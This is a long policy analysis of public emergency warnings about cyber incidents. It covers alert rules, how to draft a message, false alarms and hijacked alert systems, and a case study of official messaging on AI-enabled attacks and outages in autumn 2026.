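Two other classes of alert could carry news of a cyberattack. A Public Safety Message recommends actions likely to save lives or protect property, but an agency may send one only in connection with another alert. Only the President, the President's authorised designee or FEMA's administrator can issue a National Alert. It doesn't have to meet the three tests, it takes priority over all other alerts, and subscribers can't opt out. A 2016 law limits messages from the President to disasters, terrorism and threats to public safety, but a destructive cyberattack would qualify, so the main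 restraint is political judgement.

### Practice in other countries

The UK has sent emergency alerts to phones since 2023 and reserves them for danger to life. It has used them for severe storms and for the removal of an unexploded wartime bomb in Plymouth. A cyberattack that closed several hospitals' emergency departments could meet that standard, but a payment outage probably wouldn't at first. For most cyber incidents, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) or the affected company informs the public instead.

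Since June 2022, EU law has required member states to have a system that warns phone users about major emergencies and disasters, and each country decides when to use it. The NIS2 directive separately allows a national authority to inform the public about a significant cyber incident, or require the victim to do so, when public awareness is necessary to prevent or deal with the incident or disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. The authority must consult the victim first, which could slow the warning if the victim objects.

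A technical failure can justify a mobile alert even when there has been no attack. In June 2019 a fault at the Dutch phone company KPN cut off the 112 emergency number for several hours, and the authorities sent alerts with other ways to get help. One alert mistakenly gave the number of a newspaper's tip line.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can publicly warn about a product if there are sufficient signs that it endangers IT security. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the BSI used this power to advise against using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky sued to stop the warning and lost. A government that names a product should expect a legal challenge and needs to record its evidence before publishing the warning.

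South Korea has used mobile messages more freely. In October 2022 a fire at a data centre took down KakaoTalk, the messaging app most South Koreans use, and the government sent disaster messages about services being restored. Some people complained that this was not an emergency. The objection has some force, since people don't need to be interrupted to learn that a chat app works again.

### Writing the message

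Before acting on a warning, people usually look for confirmation by checking the news or asking family, a delay researchers call "milling". In a 1990 review of decades of disaster research, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen found that people respond better to a warning that states who is sending it, what the threat is, where it is, when to act and what to do. If a message leaves one of these out, people look for the answer elsewhere.

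The American rules require almost the same items, namely the event type, affected area, recommended action, expiry time and sending agency. A mobile alert has to fit them into 360 characters, or 90 on parts of a network that can't carry the longer version. The following example is for a payment outage in an imaginary county, where pharmacies have started turning people away.

> Lakeland County Emergency Management: Card payments and ATMs are down across Lakeland County. The cause is not yet known. Use cash for food, fuel and medicine, and buy only what you need today. If you need medicine and cannot pay, call 211. Do not give your PIN or password to anyone who contacts you. Updates at 4 PM EST on local radio. Alert ends 8 PM EST.

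The message has 358 characters, including spaces.

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Name of the agency | Lets people judge the source and check it elsewhere |
| Card payments and ATMs are down | Describes the problem as people experience it |
| Across Lakeland County | Shows who is affected, and that cards may work in the next county |
| The cause is not yet known | Answers an obvious question without guessing that it was an attack |
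| Use cash and buy only what you need | Gives a first step and discourages panic buying |
| Call 211 | Helps people who have no cash and can't wait; 211 is a US helpline for social services |
| Do not give your PIN or password | Protects people from criminals posing as their bank |
| Updates at 4 PM on local radio | Reduces the need to search for news, on a channel that works without the internet |
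| Alert ends 8 PM | Shows when the advice expires, without promising that cards will work by then |

The warning about PINs takes 60 characters but is worth the space. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, criminals quickly began posing as people who could repair the damage. An alert about a payment failure would give them an even better pretext.

The message doesn't mention AI, because knowing that an AI agent caused the outage wouldn't change what anyone in a pharmacy queue does. It also leaves out a link, although the rules allow one. A link would encourage people to tap links in alarming texts, which phishing depends on, and the website might fail when everyone opens it at once. Before sending the alert, the county has to confirm that 211 is working and has staff who can arrange medicine. A Spanish version would help, and participating phone companies have to carry it.

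### False alarms and empty warnings

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency was running a drill, but the recorded exercise message included the words "this is not a drill", and the employee later said he had thought the attack was real.

The software let one person send a live alert to the whole state, and the agency had no correction ready. It announced on Twitter after 13 minutes that there was no missile, but a correction reached phones only after 38 minutes. The agency then required two people to approve each alert. The second approval takes a few seconds and would stop most mistakes of this kind, but not one where both people believe the same false report.

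In a cyber incident, officials are more likely to misread a real event than to announce one that never happened. If a government had called the CrowdStrike failure an attack in its first hour, the crashed computers would have appeared to confirm it. A warning that describes the outage and leaves the cause open avoids this error.

Other warnings are accurate but useless. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government introduced a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism. The national level never fell below yellow, for "elevated", and the colour didn't tell people what to do differently. The government replaced the scale in 2011. A warning that AI-enabled attacks are increasing has the same weakness unless it tells people a specific step to take. If officials can't think of a step for the public, they should probably send a security advisory to the people who can act.

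### Attacks on the warning system

A cyberattack can also disable the channel officials planned to use. On 26 June 2026 a nationwide outage hit Everbridge, a company whose platform sends alerts for thousands of American cities and counties. Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026) reports that a pro-Iran group called 313 Team claimed responsibility. Two days later the same group claimed an attack on the National Weather Service, whose website was down for part of the day as a dangerous heatwave approached. Both outages were real, but the group had an interest in exaggerating its role in them.

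Washington, DC said it could still send mobile alerts for immediate threats to life, because these travel through a separate federal system. San Francisco pointed residents to its WhatsApp channel, which was reasonable for an outage at one supplier but wouldn't have helped anyone without the app or an internet connection. Each backup should depend on different equipment from the channel it replaces, and officials have to tell people about it before they need it.

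Mobile alerts need working phone networks. American public television stations can pass alerts to phone companies if the usual connection from the government fails, but this doesn't help if the phone companies can't reach their customers. A county then needs local radio, sirens, loudspeaker vans or notices on pharmacy doors. These are slow, but an attacker can't switch most of them off over the internet.

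Attackers can do more harm by taking control of an alert system than by disabling it. On 1 November 2026 hackers sent false warnings through the national emergency apps of Ukraine and Russia. *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that alerts on Ukraine's Air Alert app announced radioactive and chemical hazards and hinted at a Russian missile strike. Alerts on Russia's app told people to take shelter from nuclear warheads, and the attackers repeated the message through official regional channels. Nobody has established who was responsible.

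Ukrainian officials shut their app down. This stopped the false alerts but also the genuine ones, in a country under regular air attack. A better design would let officials revoke the stolen access while other authorized senders keep issuing alerts. The American system requires phone companies' equipment to authenticate its connection with the federal gateway and to validate each message. This makes it harder to insert a false alert between the gateway and the phone companies, but no harder to send one with an authorized sender's stolen password.

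In the Russian case, people who tried to confirm the alert on their regional channel would have found the same false message, because the attackers controlled that channel too. A second channel is useful for confirmation only if it has different passwords and staff.

### Warning without disclosure

In early December 2026, the US and British governments warned of a danger involving encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key, but withheld most of the facts about the danger. For several years, governments have been asking organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and should resist quantum computers.

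On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the cryptography, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

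*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptography researcher told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement. Both could be true, because a weakness can be very serious and still be hard to exploit for now. Rating severity and urgency separately, as the rules for mobile alerts do, would have made this clear. The notices also had different audiences, and foreign governments have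 more reason to spend years decrypting military messages than shopping receipts.

It was also unclear which discovery the agencies meant. Anthropic had published research two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that outsiders could not tell whether the warning referred to this work. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research. On the same day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the new discovery was valid and concerned other algorithms. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

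On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government about what to disclose and when. The companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected and there was no immediate threat to the public. They promised to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, but would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

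One strong argument for secrecy is that organisations need years to replace encryption across all their systems, so publishing a method for breaking it as quickly as an ordinary software flaw would leave most of them exposed. Even naming the weak algorithm could help attackers, as news of an unpatched flaw does. Organisations also don't need the name to follow the main advice, which is to move to the new standards whichever older algorithm is weak.

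But the secrecy also caused problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the speculation that followed. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, advised people to assume that both of the main older families of encryption were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods listed in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might make it possible to break 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, without a quantum computer. Soghoian worries more that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and take important systems offline. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who recommended moving promptly to the new algorithms but saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

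Valsorda's inference, whether or not it is right, shows that guidance can reveal part of a secret. The NSA told operators to find and remove certain methods, and readers asked why it had chosen those. Officials who want to keep an algorithm secret have to check what an expert could deduce from their advice, and they may as well explain the algorithm if the advice already reveals it.

Organisations also received several timetables. The NSA wanted them to speed up immediately, while the NCSC kept its existing goal of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, published that week, advises organisations to keep pace because cryptography is changing faster than they are used to. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a bank with 500 systems decide which to upgrade first.

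Officials could have told the bank which systems to protect first without naming an algorithm. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so systems holding data that must stay secret for years, such as medical records, should come before those whose data loses its value within days. The agencies could also have set a date for their next statement. Neither step would have revealed the method, which they were probably right to withhold.

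The clearest advice for ordinary people came from Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Whitehouse as saying that the public "should not worry about their bank account security". He said people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. This advice has most of what a good warning needs, including an identifiable source, a statement about urgency and a simple implied action, leaving automatic updates on.

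People also disagree about who should speak for a government. Soghoian argues that NIST should do it, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them. He also wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss what they learn. That would make reassurance more believable, though each extra person briefed increases the chance of a leak. A reasonable compromise would be to brief a few respected outsiders who could confirm the urgency without revealing the method.

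### Corrections and the all-clear

A correction should go out through the same channel as the mistaken alert, because people who saw the alert on their phones may never see a post on social media. It should cover the same area, withdraw the earlier instruction in its first sentence and say what people should do now. Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert in 2018, which is a good reason to write the template beforehand. The correction doesn't have to explain the error, and waiting for an explanation keeps people in shelters longer.

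Officials sometimes hesitate to correct the first message because they are not certain it was wrong. They can tell the public they are checking it, which is less embarrassing than issuing a correction and then reversing it. For example, they could say, "We are checking the earlier warning about tap water. Keep using bottled water until 3 PM."

It is harder to judge when to give an all-clear in a cyberattack than in a storm. Services can return while the attacker still has access, and restoring them too early may let the attacker disrupt them again. In Lakeland County, officials should wait until banks have confirmed that payments are stable, and then say which services work, which don't, and whether people should check their accounts for payments taken twice. Letting an alert expire doesn't replace an all-clear, because American phones have to keep alerts available for at least 24 hours unless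 the user deletes them, and someone could find the old instruction the next morning.

### Reviewing the decision in public

After an incident, a government has an interest in concluding that it warned people at the right time. Independent reviewers can test that conclusion and share the lessons with organisations that weren't attacked.

The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to review major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and industry, and it published reports, an idea it borrowed from air accident investigators. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese group's theft of US officials' emails. Microsoft is a major government supplier, and an agency that depends on its cooperation would have found it difficult to make such a finding.

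The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies. The investigation never produced a public report.

Other governments have moved in the opposite direction. Australia passed a law in 2024 to create a Cyber Incident Review Board that can require some organisations to hand over documents. The board looks for lessons and doesn't assign blame, which should make witnesses more open. The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, lets the EU's cybersecurity agency review major incidents at the request of the Commission or the EU's cyber crisis network.

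A useful review of a warning needs records made at the time. Participating American phone companies must keep a log of each alert for at least 12 months, so investigators can find out when a message arrived and when the companies sent it on. There is usually no such record of what officials believed. They could create one by writing down their estimates of p, B and C each time they decide whether to warn. They would have to include decisions not to warn, which don't appear in the phone companies' logs. After enough decisions, reviewers could check whether about one in five of the attacks that officials rated as 20% likely to be real actually were.

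## What governments told the public in autumn 2026

In November 2026, US officials had to warn organisations about real AI-enabled attacks while telling the public that a run of outages was not caused by an attack. On the available evidence, both messages were accurate. But people heard them in the same week, and many doubted the second.

| Date | Attacks, and warnings about them | Outages, and official explanations |
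|---|---|---|
| October | Many breaches in what specialists call "Black October" | European governments take websites offline as a precaution |
| 25 October | Canada publishes a bulletin on AI agents | |
| 12 November | | Microsoft 365 fails |
| 13 November | The FBI issues a technical alert on ARTEX | US flights stop for more than four hours |
| 16 November | Attackers put malicious code on websites of at least 178 organisations | Several large US banks have problems |
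| 17 November | | Apple services and an internal NSA network fail |
| 18 November | | US officials tell Congress the outages are separate and not an attack |
| 19 November | The European Commission confirms an AI-enabled campaign against it | |
| 30 November | Canada discloses intrusions; CISA publishes its alert | |
| 3 December | Canada says it has found no other compromised information | |
| 5 December | The FBI makes a public announcement | |

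### October's attacks and Canada's first warning

Cybersecurity specialists gave the name "Black October" to a month of breaches that they blamed on AI tools. *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026) reports that the attacks hit hundreds of companies and institutions around the world. *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (Reuters, 2026) gives two examples: hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and European governments took websites offline as a precaution after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The nickname therefore covered outages as well as attacks.

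The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned Canadians on 25 October in *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026), published the same week that Storm-0940's use of ARTEX became public. The agency explained that it was issuing the warning because an attack on a cloud provider or supplier can spread and disrupt essential services. But all the recommended steps were for organisations, so a household would have learned that the danger was growing and not what to do about it.

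### Six days of outages

Microsoft's email and office software failed on Thursday 12 November, and the problems continued until Saturday. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Several large banks had trouble on Monday, and Apple's services and an internal NSA network had trouble on Tuesday.

The FBI published its technical alert on ARTEX on the day of the flight stoppage. The FBI allowed anyone to share the alert but wrote it for security teams. It reported that attackers using ARTEX had stolen personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The developer had withdrawn the tool in October, but copies were still circulating.

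The specialist press covered the alert at once, for example in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Many other Americans probably heard of it only four days later, from reports such as ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). By then, systems at the banks and the NSA had also failed. Officials had not linked any of the outages to the tool, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), but an FBI warning about automated hacking looked like an explanation for them.

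In a confirmed attack on Monday, during the outages, hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to improve their websites, to put malicious code on sites belonging to at least 178 organisations, including CNN, Zoom and Equifax. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) mentions a separate security incident involving JPMorgan Chase customers' data. Chase was also one of the banks with service problems, so within days its customers could read both that their bank had suffered a harmless technical fault and that hackers had their data. It isn't clear whether AI played a part in either attack.

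Officials made matters worse by giving several explanations for the flight stoppage. The FAA blamed a contractor upgrading a router in Arkansas, and Ma reports that it also blamed a copper wire being replaced with fibre-optic cable. President Trump said that "very, very old equipment" had suffered a heart attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that AI may have been responsible, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name. The first three explanations could all describe the same botched upgrade, but the one from Mullin, the minister responsible for CISA, was hard to reconcile with them.

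### What officials told Congress

Six days after the first outage, Mullin, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia testified at *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*, the House Homeland Security Committee's annual hearing on threats. The fullest official account of the outages came at this hearing, which was already scheduled.

*Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) quotes Clayton's qualified denial that "based on what we know today" these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. He also said that the timing could raise questions and that Americans should ask them. Mullin said he was 98% confident that no adversary was responsible. Raia said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity, though the FBI would keep working until it was "120 percent sure".

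The three officials at the same table expressed different levels of certainty. Clayton's statement was the best because it would still have been true if investigators had found an intruder the next day.

The White House published its own denial, *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), at 10:43 that morning, 43 minutes after the hearing was due to start. Its summary is carefully worded and rules out a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity or a malign actor behind the outages. The headline opens with a flat "No Indication of a Cyberattack" and mentions the outages, but leaves out "coordinated". Anyone who had read about the 178 compromised websites two days earlier and remembered only those opening words had good reason to think them false.

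Clayton also said that so many systems were failing at once because organisations were patching and upgrading faster than before. He attributed the faster pace partly to advances in computing, which attackers were also using to search for weaknesses. The day before, he had said that the NSA's outage came from maintenance related to PHP, the programming language in which researchers had just used AI to find flaws. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) likewise reports that officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching.

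If this is right, some of the outages shared a cause, hurried patching, though they had no common attacker. A calculation with invented rates shows how much difference that could make. Suppose that about once a week, on average, a service used by millions of Americans fails. If failures are independent, the chance of five or more in six days is about 1 in 500. If hurried patching triples the rate, the chance rises to about 1 in 8. Patching doesn't explain every outage, since the FAA was replacing old equipment, not fixing a software flaw. But calling the outages "separate" made them sound like pure bad luck. It would have been clearer to say that nobody had attacked these services and that the rush to fix flaws was breaking some of them.

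### The National Cyber Director leaves

Sean Cairncross, the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity, lost or left his job on 19 November, the day after the hearing. In *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate*, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported for Axios that he was stepping down to give the president time to have a successor confirmed before January. Later accounts disagreed about why he left. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) cites two sources who called the departure amicable and two White House officials who said that Stephen Miller, the president's new chief of staff, had pushed him out for lacking strong cyber credentials.

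A White House official confirmed only that Cairncross had left, according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting cyber director. None of these accounts gives the outages as the reason for the departure. But the administration had told people not to worry about cyberattacks just the day before, so it should have expected questions, and it offered no agreed public explanation.

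On the day Cairncross left, the European Commission confirmed that what it called "an AI generated cyber campaign" had forced it to shut down several applications temporarily. A day later CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its national crime database. Greig lists the CIA and Clayton's own office among the bodies that had disclosed breaches by 1 December. These reports didn't contradict the testimony, which was about the outages, but anyone who had taken "no indication of a cyberattack" as a general reassurance would have felt misled within days.

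### Rumours, stockpiling and doubts at FEMA

People on social media were telling each other to store water and prepare to live without outside supplies for at least 90 days. The best account of these rumours is Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026), republished from States Newsroom. The 90-day figure matches a Pentagon programme called FORTRESS, which aims to let every major US military base run that long without outside help. The programme was real, but it was part of preparations for war and unrelated to the outages.

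A scheduled test of the Emergency Alert System also interrupted television and radio on 17 November. FEMA and the communications regulator had announced the date in September, and the rules require a national test at least every three years. Some people thought the test meant the government was preparing them for a catastrophe. FEMA replied on Facebook that it loved "a good fan theory" but that "there is no secret emergency happening here". The reply was accurate and easy to share, but a link to the September announcement would have made it more convincing, because people could have checked the claim themselves.

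Some prominent people also spread the fear, including Laura Loomer, a conservative activist who claimed without evidence that foreign adversaries were behind cyberattacks and urged Americans to keep cash at home. Members of Congress from both parties responded more reasonably by asking for briefings. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was unclear whether the problems were only about infrastructure, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rick Scott called for more transparency. If members of Congress thought they knew too little, ordinary voters are unlikely to have felt well informed.

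*The Washington Post* first reported the doubts inside FEMA on 19 November, and Ma's article for Fortune two days later made them more widely known. Two officials told the *Post* that they had trouble believing the outages were a coincidence. "This is scary, and there is no leadership," one of them said. The Fortune headline described FEMA officials as withdrawing extra cash, but only one of the two did so. The other had been answering anxious questions from former classmates.

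Two unnamed officials can't represent an agency of thousands, and nothing suggests that they had seen evidence of an attack. Their reaction is still worrying, because staff in the agency that would manage a national emergency had apparently not received an explanation they believed. They were probably right to doubt that chance alone had produced the cluster. Patching pressure would explain part of it, and the agency could have told them so in a short internal briefing.

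The evidence of stockpiling is limited, but it comes from people with a reason to track sales. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, wrote that the outages and apocalyptic talk on social media had increased sales of emergency supplies at Costco. Walmart also saw more shoppers stocking up. Neither report included figures for the increase. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned States Newsroom against treating viral posts as proof that public beliefs had changed, because most such theories fade as the news turns to other subjects.

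### Britain's three days of supplies

The British government was asking households to keep enough canned food, bottled water and cash for three days of disruption. Ma says the campaign helped make Americans more uneasy, because another government seemed to expect trouble.

In March 2025 the EU had already recommended that households keep supplies for the same period, and such advice covers floods and power cuts as well as cyberattacks. It gives people a specific step that helps whether payment cards stop working because of an intruder or a badly handled upgrade, so officials don't have to establish the cause first. A household that never needs the food can eat it. Because so little is lost if nothing happens, the advice is justified even if a disruption is very unlikely.

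The weakness of advising households to store food is timing. If households each buy a few extra tins over several months, supermarkets will hardly be affected, but if they all do so in one weekend out of fear, they can empty the shelves and appear to confirm that fear. A government should therefore run such a campaign in quiet months and say plainly that it is not responding to a particular threat. Britain ran its campaign during a season of alarming news. American officials could have used similar general advice in November without suggesting that an attack was under way.

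### Canada's disclosure and the later US warnings

On the evening of 30 November, the Canadian government disclosed that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks. The activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026). The government warned that it might take some websites and services offline while it installed patches, and promised that departments would notify anyone whose information was affected.

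The statement did not identify a breached system, but the foreign minister, Anita Anand, identified one separately the same day. Markovic (2026), in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, reports that Anand's department learned of a breach in its online system for export permits on 25 November. The department took the system offline and restored it on 28 November. Anand told officials to contact affected users, and Percival (2026), in *Canada’s AI cyberattack warning*, quotes her as taking the breach "extremely seriously".

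In a follow-up on 3 December, the Canadian cyber centre said there were no other incidents in which information was compromised apart from the export data, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026).

CISA's alert on agentic offensive frameworks has the same date as Canada's statement. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the "numerous" attacks had affected. The FBI followed on Saturday 5 December with a public service announcement. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this extended the FBI's November alert from one tool to a whole class. The announcement lists 102 network addresses linked to the attacks and warns that some may since have passed to harmless users. One heading offers tips "to protect yourself", but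 the first sentence below it addresses organisations.

Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau named no victims or suspects and reported no arrests. Newsweek had to get advice for individuals from an outside technologist, who had earlier recommended updates, unique passwords and two-factor authentication. The FBI could have included this brief advice in its warning.

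### What "Super Intelligence" did to the message

The FBI's announcement of 5 December uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, as the executive order requires. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but the FBI was describing agents that guess passwords and exploit combinations of minor configuration mistakes. A reader who took the term literally would have thought the attackers had something much stranger and harder to defend against.

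The November alert was easier to follow because its opening describes ARTEX as driven by a large language model, a term that security staff would recognise. The December headline contains no such familiar term, and both Skinner and Constantin had to explain to their readers that SI was the government's name for AI. Canada's page about similar attacks used the term "AI-enabled tools", so someone searching for official advice under that term might find the Canadian page and miss the American one.

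There is no direct evidence that the term "super intelligence" frightened or confused anyone. An inexpensive test would be to give half of a group the official announcement and the other half a version that says "AI" instead, then ask both halves what had happened and what they should do. Until someone runs that test, an agency could reduce the risk by writing "super intelligence, the government's term for artificial intelligence" at first use, which would add only a few words. It is unclear whether the order allows this.

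### The American and Canadian messages compared

The US government was sending two messages, so each has its own column.

| | US, on the outages | US, on AI-enabled attacks | Canada, on AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Intelligence director, homeland security secretary, FBI deputy director, White House | FBI and CISA, in separate notices | Chief information officer, foreign minister, cyber centre |
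| Audience | Congress and the public | Mainly security staff, even in the public announcement | Organisations in October; the general public, government and media in November |
| Certainty | From "based on what we know today" to "no indication whatsoever" | Attacks confirmed; number and victims withheld | Intrusion confirmed; AI use "appears" likely; one system named |
| Action requested | None for most people | Technical defences for organisations | Defences for organisations; the public told to expect interruptions |
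| Follow-up | Promise of further FBI checks and a call with industry | Second FBI notice after 22 days, and the Countershift campaign | Update on the damage after three days |

Canada did better at telling people how certain it was and what would happen next. It said it knew that someone had entered its networks but only believed that they had used AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists the general public first among the statement's audiences, and a reader without technical knowledge could understand it.

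Canada gave the public less guidance on what to do. The government warned that a website might become unavailable, but it didn't tell someone who needed to renew a permit which website that was or how to apply by phone. It also published the statement at about nine in the evening, Ottawa time, when few offices were open to answer questions.

Canada had an easier task than the United States, because it had one confirmed breach of information to explain and no run of national outages at the same time. The American agencies were handling incidents across many departments, and some may have involved secret systems or continuing investigations, which can justify withholding victims' names. But "numerous", CISA's term for the number of affected agencies, could mean eight or eighty, and it is harder to see why CISA could not give even an approximate figure.

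### Speed and trust

Canada's October bulletin came 19 days before the FBI's technical alert and 41 days before the FBI's public announcement, although the FBI says attackers had been using ARTEX since August. The Canadian bulletin gave general advice, however, while the FBI's alert contained technical details that take time to collect and check. Canada was slower to disclose its own problems. It had watched suspicious activity for several weeks before telling the public, and it disclosed the export-permit breach five days after learning of it. Five days may be reasonable if investigators needed the time to remove an intruder, but neither government has published enough to judge.

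Sanders reports that Countershift is also meant to get victims in touch with the FBI sooner, since many wait until an attack is over. Victims may be more willing to call if the government is open about what it does with their information.

The record on trust is much weaker. It shows that people were afraid after the outages and that some remained suspicious after officials explained them, but not that the explanations caused the suspicion or that better ones would have prevented it. Shoppers might have bought just as much water if Clayton had spoken on the first day. People also had other reasons to worry, including a sharp fall in the stock market and news of Iranian threats and the Pentagon's plans.

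To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison case, such as a country that had a similar run of outages but a different official response. Canada is unsuitable because it had no such outages. Retail sales data may be more useful. Costco, for example, could compare daily sales of bottled water and canned food in its American and Canadian stores before and after 18 November. The comparison would be imperfect because Americans were also shopping for Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November. Surveys taken before and after the hearing would help more, if anyone ran them.

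### The officials' best defence

On the evidence officials described, a warning of a coordinated attack would have been false. Raia said the FBI's cyber specialists had worked on the incidents "from day one" and found no malicious activity. Investigators had also found technical causes for several of the outages. A false warning could have caused cash withdrawals and panic buying on a far larger scale, and it would have made people less likely to believe the next warning. Even Mullin's 98%, taken literally, leaves only a 2% chance of an attack, well below any sensible threshold for alarming the whole country.

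This is a strong defence against the charge that officials should have warned of an attack, but it doesn't excuse Mullin for speculating about AI on television or the administration for taking six days to put together its account. Outsiders also can't check that account, because it rests on what Clayton called "digital diligence", most of which is not public. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have examined the outages independently if the government had not dismissed its members.

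Officials could also have warned and reassured the public at the same time. On 13 November, the FBI and the FAA could have said in one short statement that attackers were using AI against many organisations, and explained what to do about it. They could have added that investigators had found no sign that this had stopped that day's flights, and that the next update would come at six o'clock. Agreeing on a text within hours would have been difficult with thousands of aircraft out of position, but the two agencies could have drafted most of it in October.
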